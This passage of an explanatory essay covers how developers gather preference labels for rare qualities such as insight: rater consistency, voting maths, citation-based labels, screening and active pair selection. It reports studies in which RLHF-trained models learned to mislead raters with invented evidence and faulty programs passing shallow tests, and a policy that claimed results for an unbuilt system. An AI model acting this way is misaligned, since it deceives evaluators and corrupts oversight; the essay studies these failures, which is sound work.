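Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these signs in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as showing no attitude, 14 as constructed, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

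The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When raters scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, their two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters also differed from consistent ones in their average judgement. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but in the results section that figure is the gap in mean ratings between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the two halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.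 The consistent raters were stricter. Part of that difference could come from the scale, since someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

This evidence comes from people scoring outputs on harm and values, not comparing them for insight. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, and they leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Still, they found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers have to test each rater on the task instead of screening with a questionnaire. They also found that raters can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. For example, one rater may take "insightful" to mean new to them, while another takes it to mean new to the field. Repeating items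 won't reveal this, but asking raters to explain a few choices might.

### When training misleads the raters

Raters can be consistently wrong, and training the model can make this more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this from two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the second, ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The raters saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

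RLHF raised the raters' approval of the outputs but barely changed how many were correct. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted (the false-positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task. The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence on the reading task, and on the programming task it wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests raters tended to try. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

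The models had only 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the effect may be a different size in current systems. The programming reward also came from checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated what raters did, rather than from a trained reward model. Even so, the experiment shows why testing raters once isn't enough. Raters who can spot the reference model's mistakes may miss those of the trained policy. On the reading task, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

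### Adding raters or giving them more information

As the earlier example of three raters showed, a majority vote makes matters worse once raters do worse than chance. The same calculation works for any odd number of raters. If n raters judge a pair independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

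where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. For five raters who are each right 60% of the time, the chances of three, four and five correct votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. The table gives the majority's accuracy for panels of different sizes. In the last column, raters are right 80% of the time on half of the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | 80% on half the pairs, 40% on the rest |
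|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 58% |

The first two columns assume that raters make mistakes independently, so that one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. This is rarely true, because a fluent but false argument tends to mislead many people at once. In the last column, raters are still right 60% of the time on average, as in the first, but a panel of 25 does worse than a single rater. It gets nearly all of the easy pairs right and most of the misleading ones wrong. If the misleading pairs are the ones that contain an insight, a large panel will mislabel most of the examples of the quality that the developers want to teach.

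Giving raters more information can help more than adding raters. Raising one rater's accuracy from 60% to 75% gives about the same accuracy as a majority vote of 11 independent raters at 60%, and raising it from 40% to 60% turns a harmful label into a useful one. Developers can give raters extra time, the means to check claims, and another model's critique of an answer's flaws. They can also have two models debate which answer is better, with the rater as judge.

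Raters who get help from a model may adopt its opinion in place of their own. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports an example in which experts judged research reports, some of them specialists in a report's exact topic and others only in the wider area. When a judge model disagreed with them, the researchers showed them its reasons and let them reconsider. Both groups kept their original answer about equally often, 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, the less specialised experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while the specialists usually treated the difference as a matter of opinion. This doesn't show which answers were right, so the less specialised experts may have been correct to switch. But if raters mostly repeat what a model tells them, their labels add little information to the model's own.

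Developers should therefore test any aid on pairs with known answers. They should have some raters judge with the aid and others without it, and count good answers rejected separately from bad answers accepted. A critique that makes raters suspicious of everything would lead them to accept fewer bad answers but reject more good ones.

### Screening raters before and during the work

Screening can begin by showing each rater some pairs again a few days later, half in the original order and half with the answers swapped. A rater who picks the same answer from a given pair 90% of the time will agree with their earlier choice on about 82% of repeats, while one who guesses will agree on about 50%. The swaps are needed because a rater who always picks the answer on the left would pass every repeat in the original order and fail every swapped one.

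Raters also need a "cannot judge" option separate from "equally good", so that a rater's inability to judge a pair isn't recorded as a judgement that the answers are tied. Ghafouri and colleagues review research that found survey results change markedly when people can say they don't know. Pay should be the same whichever option a rater picks, or few will admit that they can't judge a pair. Pairs that many raters decline to judge can go to specialists.

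Written reasons help expose careless work. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked raters to explain their choices in two or three sentences that referred to the text. They flagged general readers whose reasons were generic or contradicted their choice. They also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write their reasons. When a quality is hard to put into words, a vague reason is acceptable as long as it points to something in the answer.

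None of these checks would catch a careful rater who consistently prefers well-written nonsense. To catch one, developers need pairs of answers where they already know which is better. A specialist can take an insightful answer and write a second version that reads just as well but makes a false central claim. Developers can also use old questions that later events have settled, provided the raters don't know the outcome.

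Agreement with other raters is a poor substitute for known answers when testing raters. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gave six medical experts 15 shared control items, measured their agreement and removed one expert as an outlier. This is reasonable for exam questions with a reference answer, but on a panel judging insight, the outlier may be the only person who understood the argument.

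Statistical estimates of reliability can also mistake a shared error for accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair has one hidden true preference. Its method estimates that preference from the votes, calculates how often each rater matches it, gives more weight to the raters who match it more often, and repeats until the estimates settle. If polish regularly misleads four out of five raters in the same way, the method will tend to rate the fifth as unreliable.

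A short test on pairs with known answers can only identify strong raters. Suppose raters must judge 15 of 20 pairs correctly to pass. A guesser passes about 2% of the time and a rater with 80% accuracy passes about 80% of the time, but a rater with 60% accuracy passes only 13% of the time. Distinguishing the 60% rater from a guesser with reasonable confidence would take around 150 pairs. Pooling the results for each type of rater is more practical, and developers can use the pooled results to choose between crowd workers, trained raters and specialists. The test set should include misleading answers from the current policy, and developers should replace these answers after each round of training. If a group's accuracy on pairs containing them falls below 50%, developers should stop collecting that group's labels until they find out what is misleading the raters.

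## Using later outcomes where raters cannot judge

Sometimes no rater has the information needed to make a judgement. For example, nobody can know whether an explanation holds up until someone tests it. Developers can then take their labels from later outcomes, such as how often other researchers cited a paper, whether it won a prize, or how a method scored in an experiment. These labels are plentiful and cheap, but they also reflect fame, fashion and luck, so the case for using them depends on how inaccurate raters' first impressions are.

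### How ratings change once someone tries the idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already rated. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. Each participant chose preferred topics, received an idea at random from those topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A further 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

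| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones on every measure before anyone had tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final order could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to excite reviewers less afterwards. A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to favour whatever made the AI ideas look good before they were tried.

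The first reviewers had often assumed that the method would work. The second group could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some of the fall might have come from changes to the ideas, since six AI ideas had a planned study with human participants dropped, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

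The second scores are still opinions, though better informed. The AI ideas lost a point for novelty, although running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Disappointing results may therefore have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else about the ideas. The model that produced the ideas is also old. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that experts can misjudge an idea they have only read about.

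### When an outcome makes the better label

A later outcome is a better label than a rating if it favours the better of two ideas more often. If raters choose the insightful answer only 40% of the time, an outcome that favours it 60% of the time is a clear improvement, and its noise averages out over enough pairs.

That averaging works only if the errors are unrelated to the text. Suppose one paper gets more citations than a better one because its author happened to meet the right people at a conference. The reward model can't detect this from the abstract, so it does little harm. But if the paper got more citations because its topic was fashionable, the model can identify the topic from the abstract, and more data will only make it better at rewarding fashionable topics.

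Success also has to be partly predictable from the text, as it seems to be for experiments in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, each labelled with the idea that won on more benchmarks. With a tool for looking up earlier papers, the trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair had at least one idea newer than the model's original training data. Before this training, the model did about as well as chance.

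On 45 harder pairs, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 22. Forty-five pairs are too few to be sure of the system's lead, but the specialists plainly struggled. On average, each agreed with the panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The system also picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

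Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from public leaderboards. Their small model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering reached 71.4%. Wen and colleagues saw a much larger drop, to 48%, when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning. Poor explanations may be the cause, but the pattern also fits the articulability gap.

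Outside AI research, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that language models also beat experts at predicting neuroscience findings. Wen and colleagues consider this task easier because the models only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered findings.

Experimental results are the cleanest outcomes available, because a benchmark score doesn't depend on who proposed the method. But most open questions, such as why a reform failed, have no benchmark, and the only outcome on record is how other people received an idea.

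### Learning to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as the scientific community's judgment of a paper. They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired those from the same subfield and roughly the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. If it had 40 citations, the other could have at most 28. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

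They then trained language models to read both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reason in writing, and name the paper with more citations. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and GRPO made the successful reasoning more probable. The result, Scientific Judge, is a generative reward model. The version with 30 billion parameters did as follows:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
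|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

An answer counted only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training. The judge beat it by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. The test on papers up to 2024 used wider citation gaps than the training data, at least 32 citations and at least half of the more-cited paper's total, so the judge would probably do worse on pairs with closer citation counts.

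The most interesting result for insight is that a judge trained on citations predicted reviewers' scores better than it predicted citations, even though reviewers give their scores before the citations come in. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the review test used only papers from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions. Still, it suggests that much of what the judge learned is what experts already notice on a first reading. A more informative test would use papers that reviewers rejected but later researchers cited heavily, since in those cases outcomes could provide information that raters lack.

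### Training an idea generator on predicted citations

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a policy they call Scientific Thinker. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper it writes a group of G ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other in a round robin. The reward for idea i is its share of wins:

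r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ s(i, j), summed over every j other than i

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j, and 0 otherwise. With the eight ideas per paper that they used, there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then makes the frequent winners more probable. Since each comparison has exactly one winner, the average reward in a group is always 0.5. Eight dull ideas earn as much in total as eight brilliant ones.

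After training, the larger policy's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers were newer than any in training. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided each comparison by majority vote. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person judged the ideas or carried them out. The three models were asked which of the two ideas would get more citations, the same question the reward model was asked during training. The win rate therefore shows that training against one model's guesses about citations produces ideas that three other models also tend to guess will be cited more.

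This test has some support, since the three models' majority vote picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But researchers wrote those papers after doing the work, while the policy was trained to produce ideas that score well with a judge. The ratings of AI ideas before anyone tried them suggest that accuracy on published papers may not carry over to the policy's ideas. Much of the gain also didn't depend on citations, because a policy trained with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model as its reward model still beat its starting point 73.0% of the time.

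Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that such a judge can respond to the popularity of a topic or the wording of results in an abstract. They split each of about 100,000 computer science papers into a research goal and an idea, removed the results, and trained a reward model to predict which of five citation bands the paper fell into. It predicted the right band 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5. The policy then generates several ideas for the same goal, and GRPO compares them with each other, so any bonus for a popular goal cancels out.

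Each paper in the data supplies one idea for its goal, so the reward model could reach high accuracy largely by recognising popular goals. That accuracy doesn't measure how well the model ranks different ideas for the same goal, and the policy learns only from those rankings.

Here too, language models did the final judging. A majority of three models found 52% of the trained policy's ideas impactful compared with the published idea, up from 31% before training. But GPT-4.1 approved 82% of the trained policy's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 20% of the same ones, so the absolute figures mean little. In a more worrying example from the paper, the trained policy describes a new system for detecting faked faces and claims state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, though nobody had built the system. The accompanying commentary still presents the idea as a success.

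### Learning one researcher's taste

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to penalise several faults in research ideas, including invented results, but it doesn't use outcomes. The method learns one researcher's preferences from a fixed set of judgements, then trains a policy without asking that researcher for more. Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2, and three language models also scored them. A separate reward model learned each rater's preferences.

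The reward combines taste with a set of deductions:

R = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language, removing hype and unsupported certainty, so that persuasive wording alone does not raise the score. A third model marks the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Faithfulness covers misdescribed literature and hoped-for results presented as findings. A mark of s deducts (4 − s)/4 points, and ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose up to 2 points. These deductions matter more because the training used no KL penalty.

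In tests judged by one of the language models, the full method beat a version without the quality marks in 69 of 76 comparisons, but it beat a version without the rewriting in only 45 of 76, which could be luck. The two researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, now an old model, in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Together that is 36 of 60, and a total at least that high would occur about 8% of the time if each choice were a coin toss. This is suggestive evidence at best that people like the method's ideas.

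The reward models are more informative. On the first researcher's pairs, the reward model trained on that researcher's own ratings ordered 77% correctly, and the one trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 75% correctly. On the second researcher's pairs, the corresponding figures were 80% and 75%. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings ordered only 46–67% of the two researchers' pairs correctly, though they used slightly different inputs, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the two researchers' ratings were much more similar to each other than to the language models' ratings, which is another reason to distrust win rates based only on models' ratings.

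Later outcomes can also help refine judgments of taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model score research proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality. A second model, which can see what happened later, looks for the cause of the first model's mistakes and rewrites its scoring guide. For instance, if proposals earned high marks for novelty just by claiming it, the second model might revise the guide to require evidence. A filter rejects any revision that reveals the outcome, and the method keeps a change only if it improves scoring on proposals set aside for testing. The first model can then use the finished guide to score proposals without seeing their outcomes.

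Fan and colleagues then adjust the weights to individual researchers, using 15 comparisons from each. Some of these researchers preferred opposite proposals from the same pair, a disagreement that a citation count doesn't show because it is a single total across researchers.

### Fame, fashion and timing

Citations are often criticised for rewarding known authors and fashionable topics, and the usual response is to compare papers matched on those traits. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge wasn't relying only on signs of a famous author or a broad topic. But this matching was used only to test the finished judge. The training pairs were matched by subfield and date, not by author, so the papers in a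 pair could still differ in their authors' fame and in how fashionable their topics were. In one example, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. That is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm is any good.

Votes also depend on when an item is posted. Spangher and colleagues found this for Reddit stories, and it also affects benchmarks such as LitBench, which take their labels from Reddit votes. Developers can limit comparisons to items posted at about the same time, or they can subtract the estimated effect of timing, though this may also remove some real differences in quality.

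Developers can also test whether a model relies on shortcuts. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas and found that this had little effect on their model's predictions. They then used a language model to suggest hundreds of other features their model might favour, such as complexity. Its accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 69% where it didn't. The model did not rely solely on any one of these features, but it favoured them, and training a policy on its scores would reward exaggerating them.

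Using several outcomes is a further safeguard if they have different flaws. Citations and online attention both respond to popularity, so agreement between them is weak evidence of an idea's quality. Agreement between citations and a successful replication would be much stronger evidence, but far fewer ideas have both.

### Slow outcomes and ideas that nobody noticed

Developers can't wait years to learn the outcome of each of the policy's outputs. The 2025 papers in the citation test had been out for at most 19 months. Tong and colleagues accept that some important work starts slowly and will be labeled a failure based on early citation counts. Reward models trained on older outcomes avoid the wait, but they score new ideas by the standards of an earlier period.

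*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tries to shorten the wait for outcomes by using a past cutoff date. It gives an idea generator only papers from before June 2023 and compares its ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score depends on the citations and publication venue of its most successful close match, and is zero if nothing matches. A system that consulted the literature scored 0.30 on average and one that didn't scored 0.12, while a judge model rated the two equally. However, the underlying language model had training data up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers it was supposed to predict.

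Among the better system's ideas, those that the judge model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the method would produce the same pattern even if the judge's ratings were right, because an idea unlike anything researchers later published gets zero whether it was worthless or ahead of its time. Jiang concedes that the score favours conformity.

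None of the replies deals with this problem. Matching and statistical correction can only adjust outcomes that exist, and an idea that nobody pursued has none. Overlooked papers do appear in citation data, but they lose comparisons there. Suppose an insightful paper gets noticed 30% of the time and then always beats an ordinary one. If it wins half of its comparisons when it goes unnoticed, the label is right 65% of the time, which is good enough to train on. If it wins only 30% of them, because unfamiliar work is harder to place and to read, the label is right 51% of the time and a model can learn almost nothing from it.

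Developers can estimate how many little-cited papers are good by giving specialists a random sample of them alongside well-cited ones, hiding the citation counts, and allowing enough time to check the arguments. If the specialists find many good papers in the little-cited group, their judgements should replace the citation labels for that kind of work. The specialists may miss some of the same good papers that the field missed, so this estimate is likely to be too low.

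## Finding enough examples of a rare quality

Good raters and accurate labels don't help much if the answers being compared almost never contain the quality. In the running example, only about 198 of 10,000 random pairs contain exactly one insightful answer. If raters pick that answer 60% of the time, they choose it 119 times and reject it 79 times, a net signal of about 40 labels for insight. If the answers also differ in length in nearly every pair, and raters pick the longer one 55% of the time, the preference for length is half as strong but produces a net signal of about 1,000 labels.

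Over these 10,000 pairs, learning the preference for length would lower the reward model's total penalty by about 50, and learning the preference for insight would lower it by about 4. Length is also easy to detect, whereas the model would have to learn to recognize insight from fewer than 200 examples. More random pairs would supply more examples, but learning the preference for length would still lower the penalty much more. Getting 1,000 comparisons that include an insight would take about 50,500 random pairs, which would cost about $379,000 at the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their specialists.

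### Screening answers before comparing them

The obvious remedy is to have someone read single answers first and flag the promising ones. Raters then compare each flagged answer with an ordinary answer to the same question. Suppose a screener catches 80% of insightful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are insightful and 9,900 are not, which gives these results:

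| Rule for flagging an answer | Insightful answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener flags it | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either of two independent screeners flags it | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two independent screeners flag it | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 64 | 248 | 21% |

Most of the single screener's flags are wrong because ordinary answers are so common. Even so, a comparison that includes a flagged answer is about seven times as likely to include an insight as a random pair. Requiring flags from two screeners works much better, but it misses 36 of the 100 insightful answers. The second screener only has to read what the first one flagged. Most of the improvement disappears if both screeners make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same polished nonsense.

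Screening saves money because specialists do less of the reading, although the total amount of reading doesn't fall. With one screener, getting 1,000 useful comparisons requires screening about 125,000 answers, compared with the 101,000 answers in the 50,500 random pairs. Specialists then need to make about 7,200 comparisons, costing $54,000. A second screen reduces this to about 1,400 comparisons, costing $10,400. If the first screener earns $15 an hour and spends two and a half minutes on each answer, the first screen adds $78,000. A judge model could do this screen for far less money, if it can recognise insight at all.

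A screen also determines which kinds of insight the reward model is trained on. If it catches only obvious insights, the training data will contain no subtle ones, and specialists can't correct this because they never see the answers that contain them. Developers can check for missed insights by giving specialists a random sample of unflagged answers, but this is slow because, with one screener, only about 1 unflagged answer in 470 contains an insight.

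### What rarity does to the people screening

The screener's rates of 80% and 5% probably come from a test in which good answers were fairly common, and people behave differently when good answers are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of baggage. In one experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

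*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Their reluctance increased more when they were told after each case whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that "no target" was correct. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, so the average may be exaggerated.

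Without feedback, people sometimes widen the category instead. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that participants counted milder symptoms as mental illness when clear cases became scarce, though the effect was small. A screener who has read 200 dull answers in a row might similarly start to flag the least dull ones.

The standard model of signal detection predicts how either shift would change the example if the screener's ability stays the same. A reluctant screener who catches only 60% of insightful answers would wrongly flag about 1.3% of answers that aren't insightful, so 32% of the flags would be right. A lenient screener who wrongly flags 10% would catch 89% of the insightful answers, but only 8% of the flags would be right. Reluctance isn't always a problem, since it gives specialists a cleaner set even though it misses more insights, but there is a danger that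 researchers won't know which shift has happened.

Developers can estimate how many insightful answers a screener misses by mixing known ones into the queue and counting how many the screener catches. This may also help the screener catch more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including having two people search together. The only one that worked put short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer stretches of rare targets without it, but it also increased false alarms. Reading an answer for an insight is slower and more deliberate than searching an image, so these results give developers a reason to measure screeners on the job but don't predict how well they will do.

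### Concentrating ratings on the best candidates

Developers can rate every answer briefly, then collect more ratings where they are most useful. *The New Yorker* does this in its weekly cartoon caption contest, which looks for a rare and subjective quality. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) describes a typical week with about 5,000 captions, many of them rated close to the bottom of a three-point scale. The paper's algorithm collects one rating for every caption. It then repeatedly collects a rating of the current leader and of the rival that could still plausibly be best, and stops when no rival could plausibly overtake the leader.

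Training a reward model takes many good examples, not only the best one. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (Mason, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapts the approach to find every caption whose average rating is within a chosen percentage of the best. Each round collects one rating for the caption that could plausibly be the best, which helps locate the cut-off, and one each for two uncertain captions, one just above the cut-off and one just below it. The number of ratings a caption needs grows with the inverse square of its distance from the cut-off. A caption twice as far away therefore needs only a quarter as many, and thousands of captions far below the cut-off are eliminated almost at once.

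The base rate can also vary widely between contests. In one contest, 27 captions were within 20% of the best average rating, and in another, 748 were. A developer who always kept the top 100 answers per question would include many ordinary answers in the first case and throw away most of the good ones in the second. Keeping the answers rated close to the best one avoids this, but if a question has no insightful answers, this method will return the best ordinary ones.

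These algorithms also assume that more ratings bring the average closer to the truth. That is nearly true by definition for captions, because the crowd's average determines what counts as funny, but it fails for insight if the specialists all overlook the same things.

For a language model's outputs, the first brief rating can come from a provisional reward model. The developers sample many answers to each question and send only the highest-scoring ones to raters. Sampling many answers is easy, and if 1% of answers are insightful, a set of 300 will include at least one 95% of the time. Whether raters see more insightful answers depends on how the provisional model scores them. If 30% of insightful answers land in the top tenth of scores, rating only that tenth triples their share to 3%. If only 5% do, because the model gives familiar answers higher scores, their share halves to 0.5%. Developers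 should therefore include some randomly chosen answers in every batch, both to measure this effect and to find insightful answers that the provisional model scores too low.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Active selection uses a model's estimates to choose the pairs it should learn most from. The results so far are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs selected by first keeping the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then keeping the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Selection raised win rates no more than random choice did, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. But with one small model, several runs on random pairs lost much of their accuracy on standard tests, while runs on selected pairs did not.

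Oh and colleagues suggest that they got this result because a policy's random answers are already informative. That is plausible for helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction-following, the qualities they tested, because nearly every pair of answers differs in them. It is false for insight, because 98% of random pairs contain no insightful answer. The experiment also used only one selection method and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it isn't good evidence against active selection for rare qualities.

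*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods and got better results. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote an answer, and an ensemble of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection method then picked one pair of answers, and a large language model labeled it. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, for a policy trained with DPO (averaged over four benchmarks) and for a reward model on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard test for reward models.

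| How the pair was chosen | Answers rated per prompt | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The best and the worst, after rating every answer | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always a large model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
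| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large expected gap in quality did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less from this selection, needing about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection. Pairing two strong answers did worse than choosing pairs at random, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the weak signal in comparisons between similar answers.

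For a rare quality such as insight, the most useful pair of answers has a large gap in insight and almost none in anything else. The pair with the largest gap is often a poor choice because it differs in other ways too. An insightful answer and a confused one also differ in clarity, accuracy and probably length, and a reward model can predict the winner from any of these. Developers can approximate the most useful pair by matching each flagged answer with an unflagged answer of similar length and clarity. They could also have a model rewrite an insightful answer without its central idea, and have the same model paraphrase the original so that the reward model can't predict the winner from which answer was rewritten.

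Selection by uncertainty can also miss insightful answers if no member of the ensemble has learned to detect insight. Each member will give an insightful answer and a similar ordinary one nearly the same score, so the members will agree and the method won't treat the pair as uncertain. Active selection can enlarge a set of examples that the reward model has begun to recognise, but the first few hundred have to come from another source.

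*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests whether the resulting reward model picks a better answer out of eight, which is more relevant than average accuracy. Its method beat a simpler selection rule by a good margin, and it beat D-optimal design, an established statistical method for choosing informative measurements, by a smaller one. But other reward models judged which answers were better, so the test could miss any quality that those models miss.

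### Borrowing examples from stronger models and people

If the policy rarely produces insight, developers can take examples from a stronger model, published work, or specialists hired to write them. A few thousand of these off-policy examples, so called because the policy didn't write them, could replace a very large search through the policy's own answers. But if every insightful answer comes from a specialist and every ordinary one from the policy, the reward model can reach full accuracy by recognising the specialists' style instead of insight. The policy can then raise its score by copying the specialists' mannerisms.

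Reward models are influenced by which model wrote a text. *RewardBench 2* found that they slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, even after separating them by training data. The large-versus-small pairing in the table above may be another example. The large model's answer always won, so a reward model could learn to recognise the large model. Training on these pairs gained only 10.0 points, against 27.8 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the narrow range of the data, which would have a similar effect.

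A reward model can learn to recognise the source of an answer from the text itself, even if the source is hidden. It works better to include each source among both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that some of the specialists' ordinary answers lose to the policy's rare insights. This is especially important for human-written examples, because raters also tend to guess who wrote a text and may judge it accordingly. Developers can then test the reward model on pairs in which the policy wrote both answers. If the model is much less accurate on these pairs, it has probably been relying on the source.

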